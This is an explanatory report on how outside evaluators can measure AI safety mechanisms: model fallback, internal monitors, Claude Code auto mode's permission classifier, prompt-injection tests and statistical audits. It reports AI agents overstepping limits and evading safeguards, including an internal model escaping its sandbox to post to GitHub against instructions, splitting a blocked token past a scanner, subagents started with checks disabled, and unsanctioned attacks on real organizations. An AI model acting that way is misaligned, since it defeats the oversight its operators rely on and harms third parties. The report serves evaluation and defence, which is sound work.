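When a safeguard blocks a request, the product can refuse it or hand it to a less capable model, which is called fallback. Anthropic uses both. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains the usual sequence. Classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. If a classifier flags something, Claude reruns the request on another model in the same conversation, and the conversation stays on that model until the user switches back.

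The classifiers cover offensive hacking techniques, much of the biology that could serve harmful as well as legitimate purposes, attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its output, and a narrow set of tasks in developing frontier language models. For the first two, the replacement depends on the model the user selected. Anthropic's *Model configuration* gave these rules for Claude Code in November 2026:

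| Selected model | After a cybersecurity flag | After a biology flag |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5 | Refusal |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Refusal |

The rules were different in June, when Axios reported that Fable 5 routed higher-risk requests in biology as well as cybersecurity to Opus 4.8. Two different replacement models could therefore have answered the same biology test in June and November.

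Fallback to another model can explain a whole set of test results. Anthropic's classifiers fired consistently across every cyber capability evaluation it tried on Fable 5.1, and it concluded that the model's performance on cyber tasks was nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. A researcher who selected Fable 5.1 and ran the same tests would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8.

In Anthropic's own apps, users are supposed to be told when the model changes. Constellation Research reported some backlash over the downgrades when Fable 5 launched, and Anthropic said it would show each switch. A notice in the conversation explains that the model has changed, and a label on the response names the model that answered. Anthropic makes the same promise for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 and describes all fallbacks as transparent. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation,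 and they can edit the request or send it to the other model themselves.

Anthropic documents a notice in Claude Code's main conversation, but the notice is easier to miss when an agent does the work. When a subagent's request triggers the safeguard, the program can rerun it on the replacement model while the session's selected model stays the same. Before version 2.1.318, this happened even if the user had chosen to be asked first. In later versions, that choice makes the subagent fail instead. A long task could therefore include work by a model the user never selected, even though the main conversation hadn't switched models.

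A fallback can also start before the user has asked anything unusual. Claude Code's first request includes background such as the project's instruction file and recent Git status, so a repository full of security material can trigger the classifier by itself. A security researcher's normal project folder might therefore change the model for the rest of the session. To check whether the user's customizations are the cause, Anthropic suggests restarting with `--safe-mode`, which leaves them out.

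The replacement model keeps the flagged request's effort level, which sets how much work a model puts into an answer. A session on Opus 5.5 at its default of medium stays at medium when it falls back to Opus 4.8, although Opus 4.8 normally starts at high. The user may then get worse answers than someone who chose Opus 4.8 directly.

Developers whose software calls the model through Anthropic's API must configure fallback themselves. Until they do, according to Anthropic, a blocked request returns status code 200, which normally means success, along with a reason for stopping. A testing script that checks only the status code would record the request as completed. When a company configures fallback for a chatbot built on the API, its users learn about the switch only if the company tells them.

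This also affects formal evaluations. In the documentation for its testing framework, Inspect, the UK's AI Security Institute warns that Inspect treats a refusal as ordinary output by default. The task usually scores zero, so the refusal looks the same as a failed attempt. A setting called fail_on_refusal makes refusals obvious. When a fallback model answers instead, the API doesn't report which category of safeguard stopped the first attempt, so the evaluator may know that a switch happened but not why.

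Customers can verify that the notices appear when a request triggers a fallback. To verify that every switch comes with a notice, they would need the developer's logs or a comparison of the answers.

### Mechanisms that stay inside the developer

A developer also needs mechanisms to protect itself from its own models while its staff use them, and these may never reach customers. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described one built for an internal model that could work alone for long periods. OpenAI had credited this model with disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry.

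During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. In one case it was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its work to the public GitHub repository. In another case a scanner blocked an authentication token, so the model split the token in two and reassembled it later.

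Checking actions one at a time can miss this behavior, because each step may look acceptable. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence. If the sequence seems to bypass a limit set by the user or a safety boundary, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. OpenAI then restored limited internal access.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. It reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that the ones they missed were all low-severity. OpenAI gave no miss rate, false alarm rate or number of replays, and it acknowledged that a replay doesn't always reproduce the misbehavior. Its severity ratings are also open to argument, since one missed action was a command that would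 have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on that machine if it hadn't timed out.

Outsiders can check only a small part of this account. The submission to GitHub was public, and later record-setting entries in the contest cite it, which supports the claim that the model posted something it had been told to keep on Slack. OpenAI's description is the only evidence for the sandbox escape, the monitor, the replays and the absence of serious incidents after access resumed.

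OpenAI announced more internal monitoring in August, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to Constellation Research, the changes include wider monitoring of the model's written reasoning during long sessions and training runs, and a multistage system that runs at every token (the small unit of text a model produces) and escalates concerns. These changes affect how OpenAI develops models, so a customer can't infer from them that the public product has the same monitor.

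Anthropic has disclosed somewhat more about its internal monitoring, including figures, which OpenAI's July post didn't provide. According to Anthropic, it caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely starting subagents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. That figure counts only what the monitor caught. Anthropic also tested whether the model could carry out hidden tasks undetected by a monitor using Opus 4.8, the model that now runs its main offline monitoring. On the LinuxArena benchmark, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. These figures aren't the monitor's miss rates, because an attempt can also fail when the model can't do the task.

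By late 2026, a tester with one ordinary account could run into any of these gates, and each leads to its own mistake:

| Kind of gate | Who can see it | What evidence shows its state | What the tester would wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build-time flag | The developer; outsiders see only the code left in their copy | The source together with the flag values for each build | The developer has no such mechanism |
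| Runtime flag | The developer; users may see effects | Status displays and debug logs, for that account and date; samples from other accounts | Every customer has the same protection |
| Organization's settings | Its administrator; users see some messages | The managed settings and the session's log | The developer turned the feature off for everyone |
| Vetted access | Anyone can read the published rules; approved customers see the difference | The access terms and a test on an approved account | The model refuses this request for everyone |
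| Fallback | Users of the developer's apps; API customers, if they check the response | The notice, the label on the answer or the API's stop reason | The selected model wrote the answer |
| Internal-only monitor | The developer's staff | The developer's reports, or access to its internal systems | The developer monitors its own use no more closely than its customers' |

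## Measuring a safety mechanism in the product as configured

Once an evaluator knows that a mechanism is active on her account, she can measure what it examines and how often it is right. The error rate she gets will depend on the configuration, on which actions she counted as dangerous, and on whether she tested the mechanism by itself or the whole product. She can keep these influences apart by working in five steps:

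1. Record the configuration.
2. Define a dangerous action, in writing, before testing.
3. Test the mechanism alone.
4. Test the whole product.
5. Explain the gap between the two results.

The main outside example is *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Code's auto mode by giving the agent ambiguous cleanup jobs. It found that auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous actions. Anthropic had published a miss rate of 17%.

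### Recording the configuration

Ji and colleagues ran Claude Code in auto mode with Sonnet 4.6, signed in with an API key, and limited each run to ten minutes and $5. They date their results to April 2026 because Anthropic can change the classifier between versions.

They selected auto mode with a command-line option, which Claude Code reads before any settings file. If an evaluator instead writes "auto" in the project's own settings file, Claude Code ignores the entry and starts in its built-in default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. In recent versions that default is usually auto mode, so she might never notice. In an older version on an Enterprise plan, she would test Manual mode and report it as auto. The record should therefore give the mode the session ran in as well as the one she requested.

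Keeping the version fixed can also be difficult. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents in restricted environments, froze Claude Code at version 2.1.206 and tested three models with it. Anthropic then released Opus 5, which that version couldn't run, so the benchmark used version 2.1.220 for Opus 5 alone and recorded the exception. It also excluded the failed attempts under the old version, in which the agent never received a usable answer from the model. Those attempts could otherwise have been counted as runs in which the model broke no rules.

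### Deciding what counts as dangerous

Ji and colleagues wrote four kinds of task: deleting old branches of a code repository, cancelling stale jobs on a computing cluster, restarting unhealthy services, and deleting old stored files. In each task, the intended targets are among others that look very similar. For example, when the user asks the agent to cancel a stale job for ticket 4812, the cluster also holds jobs belonging to other people or other tickets. For every prompt, a fixed rule uses the ticket number, owner and queue to list the targets the agent may touch. An action counts as dangerous if it affects anything else.

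Two people who apply this rule should assign the same labels, but they might not agree with the rule. Anthropic's own rule is stricter in some respects. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and to read "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. In one of Ji and colleagues' prompts, the user says only that the stale job "could use attention", and their rule permits the agent to cancel it. A classifier that followed Anthropic's instructions might block the cancellation, and Ji and colleagues would count the block as a false alarm.

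An evaluator also has to decide how to count side effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of how coding agents get approval for commands, describes two cases that auto mode allowed. In one, the user asked Claude Code to deploy a project by running a particular tool, which also overwrote a source file. In the other, the user asked for a specific database migration command, which also dropped three tables. Auto mode was right both times if the test is whether the user authorized the command, but wrong both times if the test is whether the user wanted the effects. The study's own system, which checks a report of each command's effects before deciding, blocked both commands.

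Either definition is defensible, but an evaluator should write down which one she will use before she sees the results. Otherwise, she can more or less choose her miss rate by choosing the definition.

### Testing the classifier on 253 actions

Ji and colleagues varied each of the four jobs by how explicit the request was (four levels), how many targets it covered (four levels), and whether the environment was low-stakes or high-stakes (two levels). This gave 4 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 128 prompts. They ran each prompt once, in an isolated container where substitute command-line tools logged every change. One run timed out before producing anything.

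Across these sessions, the agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus judged each action by comparing it with the list of permitted targets. A person checked 50 of the judgments and agreed with 44. Reversing all six disputed labels would lower the overall miss rate only to 79.6%, so the judge's errors probably don't explain the result.

| Actions | Dangerous, blocked | Dangerous, allowed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, allowed | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
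|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examined by the classifier (160) | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Never examined (93) | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |
| All (253) | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The 95% interval for the overall miss rate is 73.8% to 87.4%. Ji and colleagues calculated it by resampling whole prompts instead of single actions, because actions from the same session tend to be similar.

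The 93 unexamined actions, 36.8% of the total, were edits to files inside the project folder, which skip the classifier by design. Ji and colleagues confirmed from the debug log that the classifier was not called for these edits.

These edits could do damage because the test kept its lists of jobs, services and stored files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it opened the list and removed the entry. The effect was largest in the storage cleanup, where 49 of the 78 missed actions were such edits. This partly reflects the test environment, since deleting a line from a local file wouldn't cancel anything on an ordinary cluster. Ji and colleagues reply that some real projects do keep live state in files, such as those that define a company's servers in code. The gap in coverage is serious for a customer with such a project but may hardly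 matter to someone writing a phone app.

The classifier's errors on the actions it did examine are harder to attribute to the environment. It missed 64 of 91 dangerous actions but also blocked nearly a third of the harmless ones, so leniency alone doesn't explain its errors. Raising the stakes made it block more actions but didn't make it much better at telling dangerous ones from harmless ones. Across all actions, the miss rate fell from 88.1% in the low-stakes environments to 74.7% in the high-stakes ones, while the false alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

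Ji and colleagues also suggest that the classifier flags broad operations more readily than precise ones. The miss rate was 94.4% for prompts that named a single target and 77.6% for those with the widest scope. The printed intervals overlap (83.3% to 100%, and 65.6% to 88.9%), although Ji and colleagues write that they don't. They also warn that the mix of jobs accounts for part of the trend, so it needs further testing before it's treated as a finding.

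### Why 81% and 17% can both be right

Anthropic's 17% figure comes from 52 real actions in which Claude Code went beyond what an Anthropic employee had asked for. Anthropic found them in sessions where the employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set is small because it includes a case only if the agent attempts something dangerous in real work and somebody notices. If 17% means 9 misses out of 52, the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

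Anthropic could only include dangerous actions that someone had noticed, and the ones nobody noticed may also be hard for a classifier to detect. All of the sessions belonged to staff. Liu and colleagues found separate classifier templates for staff and customers, and Anthropic doesn't specify in the post which one it used for this test.

The 0.4% false alarm rate comes from a much larger sample of 10,000 tool calls, also from staff. It reflects a choice to accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. Auto mode's classifier works in two stages, a quick yes-or-no filter followed by slower reasoning about whatever the filter flags. The filter alone would miss only 6.6% of the 52 actions but would block 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding the second stage cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 10,000 calls include file reads and project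 edits, which skip the classifier. If they do, the false alarm rate on the calls the classifier examined is higher than 0.4%.

Ji and colleagues call the two sets of figures different workloads and no contradiction. Anthropic sampled mistakes that arose in everyday work, while they built a stress test in which every permitted target has forbidden neighbors. A made-up example shows how far apart the results can be for one classifier. Suppose it misses 10% of dangerous actions when the authorization is clear and 70% when it is ambiguous. If ambiguous cases are 12% of the dangerous actions in daily work, the overall miss rate there is

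0.88 × 0.10 + 0.12 × 0.70 = 0.17,

and in a test that contains only ambiguous cases it is 70%.

Anthropic's description of its own misses fits this account. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For instance, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a pull request without mentioning a forced overwrite of its history. Ji and colleagues tested only cases of this type. The studies therefore show the same weakness in the classifier and differ only in how much of the workload is affected by it.

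The figure to set beside Anthropic's 17% is 70.3%, not 81.0%, because the 17% describes the classifier and the 81.0% also includes actions the classifier never examined. The published miss rates for auto mode's classifier vary widely even among tests that Anthropic ran or commissioned:

| Dangerous actions tested | Number | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Staff sessions in which the agent overstepped | 52 | 17% |
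| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands swapped into a permission prompt | 1,053 | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after fixes | not stated | 7% |
| Ji and colleagues' ambiguous jobs, examined actions only | 91 | 70.3% |

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the attacks that the classifier missed to strengthen it, and Apollo then tested it again. The 7% miss rate, down from 12%, covers both the attacks Anthropic had seen and a set it hadn't. On the unseen set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, but it missed about 2% of those it had caught. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, and the same warning applies to every row of the table.

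### From error rates to the share of harm stopped

A customer or regulator usually wants to know how much of the danger a mechanism removes across everyone who uses the product. Extending the calculation for Tern to many accounts takes one more term, g, the share of sessions where the mechanism is on. With c for coverage and m for the miss rate,

share stopped = g × c × (1 − m).

Ji and colleagues publish m as 70.3%, and coverage can be calculated from their two miss rates. The share of dangerous actions stopped overall (1 − 0.810) must equal coverage times the share stopped among examined actions (1 − 0.703), so c = 0.190 / 0.297 = 0.64. The counts give the same result. Of the 253 actions, 142 were dangerous, and the classifier examined 91 of those, or 0.641.

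Coverage, c, concerns only the dangerous actions, of which 51 in 142, or 35.9%, went unexamined. The published 36.8% is the unexamined share of all actions, including harmless ones, so subtracting it from 100% does not give c. The two percentages are close here but could be far apart in another test.

Auto mode was on in every session of Ji and colleagues' test, so g = 1 and the share stopped is 0.64 × 0.297 = 19%, which matches the 27 blocked actions out of 142. If a developer switched the same mechanism on for half of all sessions, it would stop 9.5%. Coverage also limits what a better classifier could achieve, since even one with no misses would stop at most 64% of the dangerous actions in this workload.

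These calculations assume that sessions with the mechanism contain a proportionate share of the dangerous actions, which may not be true. If cautious users are more likely to switch it on, the half of sessions that have it might contain only 30% of the dangerous actions, and the mechanism would stop 0.30 × 0.19 = 5.7% of the total. The formula also assumes the same coverage and miss rate in every session, but these vary when customers have different versions or do different work.

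A further assumption is that a blocked action stays blocked. Ji and colleagues give the example of a job that the agent could cancel either by running a command or by editing the list of jobs. The classifier blocks the command but does not check the edit. If an agent tried the command and then made the edit, the attempt would count as a blocked action even though the job was removed.

Finally, the formula includes only one mechanism, though a session without auto mode may have a sandbox or a person approving each command. The term g is often the hardest to find because an outsider has to estimate it by comparing accounts.

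### Testing the whole product

According to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, testing a control by itself locates its weaknesses more precisely, while testing controls together can reveal faults that appear only in combination. Evaluators need both kinds of test, because a mechanism can perform well by itself and still change little about what happens to the user.

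Ji and colleagues made this comparison by running the same 128 prompts with permission checks bypassed. The agent finished the job without touching anything it shouldn't in 38 runs (29.7%) without auto mode and 42 (32.8%) with it. With one run per prompt, chance could easily account for a difference of four.

Auto mode blocked 27 dangerous actions but gained perhaps four safe completions. The gain was smaller because one missed action is enough to spoil a job, and because the 22 false alarms stopped the agent from doing things the user had asked for. Safe completions of the service restarts rose from 14 to 19 out of 32, because the classifier caught unauthorized restarts in the live environment. In the storage cleanup they fell from 7 to 6, because the classifier blocked some legitimate steps while most of the damage came from edits it did not examine. Safe completions of the branch and cluster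 jobs did not change.

Auto mode can be compared not only with bypassing every check but also with Manual mode, which many customers would otherwise use and where a person is the safety mechanism. In Anthropic's trial with 1,053 paid testers, the testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They worked in an environment built for the study, with nothing of their own at risk, so developers guarding a live database might do better. Even so, a mechanism that falls well short of perfect judgment may still do better than a tired person.

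Anthropic also compared the modes in real use. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and used a model to grade the harm. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

This is closer to what customers experience than any staged test, but users chose their own mode, so the groups may differ in other ways, such as the work they gave the agent. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more readily for harmless reasons, the share of those sessions with serious harm falls even if auto mode prevents nothing.

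### No successes in 720 attempts

In its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic reported the results of prompt injection tests it had commissioned from a company called Trajectory Labs. In prompt injection, an attacker tries to redirect an agent by planting instructions in material the agent reads. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with a comparable review mode.

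The tested configuration differed from the one customers use. Trajectory Labs connected both products to the browser through software it built, so the test left out the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own Chrome extensions. Anthropic therefore describes the results as "a measurement of the underlying model" rather than of everything that might protect a customer. The test also used Claude Code 2.1.205, but auto mode became the default in version 2.1.228 or later.

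The missing safeguards would, if anything, make the real product safer than the test suggests. But the result gives little evidence about auto mode's classifier, because the models resisted nearly every attack by themselves and left it almost nothing to stop. With permission checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, that is about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts.

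The test is more informative about OpenAI's mechanism. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time in full-access mode and 5.83% of the time in automatic-review mode. If the two modes differ only in the review, the review prevented about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

A result of zero successes is also consistent with a true success rate above zero. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The largest p for which this chance is at least 5% is roughly 3/n, which gives an upper bound of about 0.4% for n = 720.

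But ten runs of one scenario aren't ten independent attacks. They use the same planted text, the same task and the same model, so an attack that fails once will probably fail again. In the extreme case, where all ten runs always agree, the test has only 72 separate results and the upper bound is about 4%. Between the extremes, statisticians use an effective sample size,

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how closely runs of the same scenario agree, from 0 to 1. With ρ = 0.5, the 720 runs are worth about 131 independent ones, and the bound is 2.3%. Nobody can estimate ρ from the auto mode results themselves, because all of them are the same.

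Even the 4% applies only to attacks like the 72 that Trajectory Labs wrote. Trajectory Labs refined those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, while a real attacker could refine theirs against the model the target uses. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), which tests whether guardrails respect authorization, groups its statistics by its 40 scenarios and describes them as a summary of its own cases, not as real-world failure rates. OpenAI made a similar point when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September, adding that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

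Simon Willison responded to the August figures by asking for more independent confirmation. According to Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported successful attacks on auto mode later that month, in small samples outside the 72 scenarios. Crosley also notes that auto mode changed in version 2.1.257, released on September 1, which added a one-time prompt before the agent first reads a file outside its working folders. This extended review to some actions that had previously gone unchecked, so a coverage figure from August may no longer hold.

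### Tests with the safeguards off

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) "deliberately disables developer-implemented cyber-classifiers" in its cyber tests, according to its technical report, as quoted by Willison. On September 28, 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people install. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off and that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

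Those percentages describe the model in simulated conditions, without the classifiers that OpenAI's ordinary customers have. The 29.2% figure therefore isn't the chance that a company's own Astra agent will attack someone's software. The classifiers don't justify dismissing the result either, because AISI didn't measure how many of these attacks they would stop.

There are good reasons to test a model without its safeguards. When a classifier blocks a request, testers can't see what the model would have done, so a low score doesn't show that the model is incapable. The model's own ability matters because safeguards can fail, attackers can find ways around them, and developers give some vetted customers looser ones. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect real adversaries to have, so that any error in the risk estimate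 is on the cautious side. A test without safeguards also supplies the baseline for judging them. For example, the 5.83% needs to be compared with the 19.03% for Codex with full access.

Such tests can be hazardous, so evaluators who remove a developer's safeguards need to provide their own containment. In another AISI evaluation, agents working on a cybersecurity challenge had access to the live internet. AISI ran the challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. Willison found this unsurprising, given the internet access and the missing classifiers.

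Researchers also bypass permission checks so that an agent can work for hours without waiting for approval. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) compares how Claude Code and Codex tried to improve a score on Quran recitation data. Claude Code ran with its permission checks skipped. Codex never asked for approval either, but it ran in a sandbox that restricted where it could write. This difference may not matter for a study of research methods, but someone who later searched the session logs for dangerous actions would be comparing Claude Code without its permission checks to Codex in a sandbox.

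A test with the checks bypassed may describe the product as some customers use it. Anthropic reported in August that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypassPermissions mode. Results from auto mode don't apply to those sessions.

The most useful test is to run the same tasks with the mechanism on and off and change nothing else, as Ji and colleagues did. Any customer can do this with auto mode, because Anthropic provides a setting that bypasses the checks. Only OpenAI can turn off the cyber classifiers on its servers, so an ordinary customer can't run this test on them.

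## Finding hidden differences from behaviour alone

A customer who can't turn a mechanism off can still look for accounts or dates for which it is off. Without source code or the developer's help, an outside evaluator can send the same requests from different accounts, plans, regions and interfaces, repeat them on later dates, and compare the results. With enough accounts and requests, she can establish that two groups of users are treated differently and estimate the size of the difference, but finding the cause is much harder.

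### Matched requests in random order

Suppose an evaluator suspects that a coding agent blocks more dangerous commands for Business customers than for Personal ones. She writes a fixed set of requests, some that the agent should block and some that are harmless, and sends them all from both kinds of account. She keeps everything else the same, including the region, interface, model and program version. To compare regions as well, she varies the region and keeps the plan fixed.

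If a tester sends the Business requests on Monday and the Personal requests on Tuesday, an update on Monday night will look like a difference between plans. Sending both sets in one random order spreads the update's effects across the two groups. Each request also needs a fresh session, because one flagged request can affect the rest of a conversation, as happens when Claude falls back to another model.

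Models generate text partly at random, so the same account can get different answers to the same request. The evaluator therefore repeats some requests on one account within a short time to see how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put 1,506 survey questions to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and found that 27% of its opinions differed between them. When they ran each version twice, the answers differed between runs 2.8% of the time for the older version and 7.0% for the newer one, so most of the 27% was a real change.

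The same model can answer the same request differently even when random word choice is turned off. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 requests to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, with every system set to pick the most probable next word. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. An evaluator should therefore count differences in outcomes, such as whether the product blocked the request, rather than differences in wording. Whoever labels the outcomes shouldn't know which account each one came from.

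### How many accounts and how many requests

If a runtime flag turns a mechanism on for a fixed 5% of accounts, a researcher with one account has a 5% chance of encountering it, however many requests she sends.

With n independently assigned accounts, the chance that at least one has the mechanism is

1 − 0.95^n.

If 5% of accounts have a mechanism, an evaluator needs 59 independently chosen accounts for a better than 95% chance of including at least one that has it. If all 59 lack the mechanism, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of accounts like hers have it. But 59 accounts in one organization may not be independent, because a developer can set a flag for the whole organization. And if the developer reserves the mechanism for its staff, testing more customer accounts will not reveal it.

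The evaluator also needs enough requests to recognize the mechanism when she meets it. Suppose a product blocks 10% of her test requests without the mechanism and 20% with it. She wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The usual approximation for the number of requests in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80] / (0.20 − 0.10)² = 196,

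or about 200. The number rises quickly as the difference shrinks. Telling 10% from 15% takes about 680 requests per group, and telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500.

The 200 requests have to be independent, and whether they are depends on what she wants to compare. With 200 requests from one Business account and 200 from one Personal account, she can show that those two accounts differ, but not that the plans do, because a flag unrelated to the plan could be on for one account and off for the other. To compare plans, she needs many accounts on each.

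Pooling all the accounts creates a different problem, because it dilutes an effect that only some of them experience. Suppose the developer turns on a mechanism that raises the block rate from 10% to 20%, but only for 5% of accounts, and the evaluator compares the average block rate before and after. The average rises only from 10% to 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 20% = 10.5%, and detecting that increase takes about 58,000 requests in each period.

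Testing accounts one by one is more efficient but produces more false alarms. If she tests 59 accounts at the 5% level and none has the mechanism, about three will look unusual anyway. Dividing the 5% among the 59 tests solves this, but each account then needs roughly 440 requests. Because each test has only an 80% chance of detecting the mechanism, she also needs 74 accounts, not 59, for a 95% chance of finding at least one that has it. Running that many accounts may break the product's terms, so she should find out beforehand what legal protection testers have.

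### Changes between dates

In an early study comparing model behaviour across dates, Chen and colleagues put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's API. One set contained 100 sensitive questions that the models weren't supposed to answer directly, and the researchers labelled every response by hand.

| Model and request | Answered directly, March | Answered directly, June |
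|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with a jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with a jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

The jailbreak placed each question in a story with instructions for the model to play an amoral chatbot. GPT-4's drop from 21 answers to 5 is too large to attribute to chance. GPT-3.5's rise from 2 to 8 is much less certain with only 100 questions.

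Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added "a stronger safety layer" to GPT-4. Their data would also fit new training that made the model itself refuse more often. GPT-4's responses to these questions also shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because it stopped explaining its refusals. A short stock apology could come from a separate filter or from a model that has learned to write one.

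The study also shows how the choice of measure can create an apparent decline. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started adding formatting marks around its code, and 70% of the programs passed once the researchers removed them. Similarly, if a safety test detects refusals by searching for the words "I'm sorry" and a new version words its refusals differently, the safeguard will seem to have disappeared.

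Testing on only two dates also can't show when a change happened or whether it was temporary. *ChatLog* (2023) put the same questions to ChatGPT every month and, for some data, every day. Daily sampling can catch a safety measure that lasts only a week. A safety evaluator could include a few fixed requests in every session and run the full test only when the responses to those requests change.

### Tests for a substituted model

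Most later research addresses the related problem of whether a provider is serving the model it claims to. Providers can save money by swapping in a smaller model or quantizing the original (storing its numbers less precisely). *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a comparison between two samples of text, one from the provider and one from a trusted copy of the model.

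Their test measures how similar the texts are within each sample and between the two:

average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B.

If both samples come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. To see how far from zero it could get by chance, the tester can shuffle the texts between the two samples many times and recalculate each time. Gao and colleagues measured similarity by counting the positions at which two texts have the same token or character. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 responses to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with watermarked output.

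They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (one provider's service for one model) that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the models Meta had released, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang cofounded Together AI, one of the providers that passed.

The measure of similarity determines what this test can find. Gao and colleagues point out that a test comparing only whether each answer is correct would detect only differences in accuracy. Similarly, an evaluator who recorded only whether the product blocked each request would be back to comparing block rates. The prompts matter just as much. Many of Gao and colleagues' prompts asked the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, so a provider could have added or removed a classifier for dangerous requests without affecting the result.

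Cai and colleagues found that the test works much less well when a provider substitutes the model only some of the time. When 20% of responses came from a quantized version, the test did no better than chance. Many safety mechanisms also act on only a small share of requests.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) make better use of each request. They send a prompt once to the provider and 100 times to a local copy of the model, then rank all 101 responses by how predictable their words are to the local copy. If the models are the same, the provider's response is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Over 100 prompts, the provider's responses should be spread evenly across the rankings, and a cluster at either end means that something differs.

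This method comes closer to detecting a changed safeguard. Zhu and colleagues gave two models hidden instructions to ignore their usual limits. Using prompts from ordinary conversations, the test reliably detected the change in all six combinations of model and instructions. A developer's hidden safety instructions might also affect ordinary answers enough to detect, though their effect could be subtler than a jailbreak's. The test was poor at detecting 8-bit quantization, which changes a model only slightly. It also needs a local copy of the model, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

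Log probabilities allow an even more sensitive test. A model assigns a probability to every candidate token before choosing one, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send only the letter "x", request one token of output, and average each candidate's log probability over several requests. They then compare two sets of these averages by calculating the average absolute difference. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training, and hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

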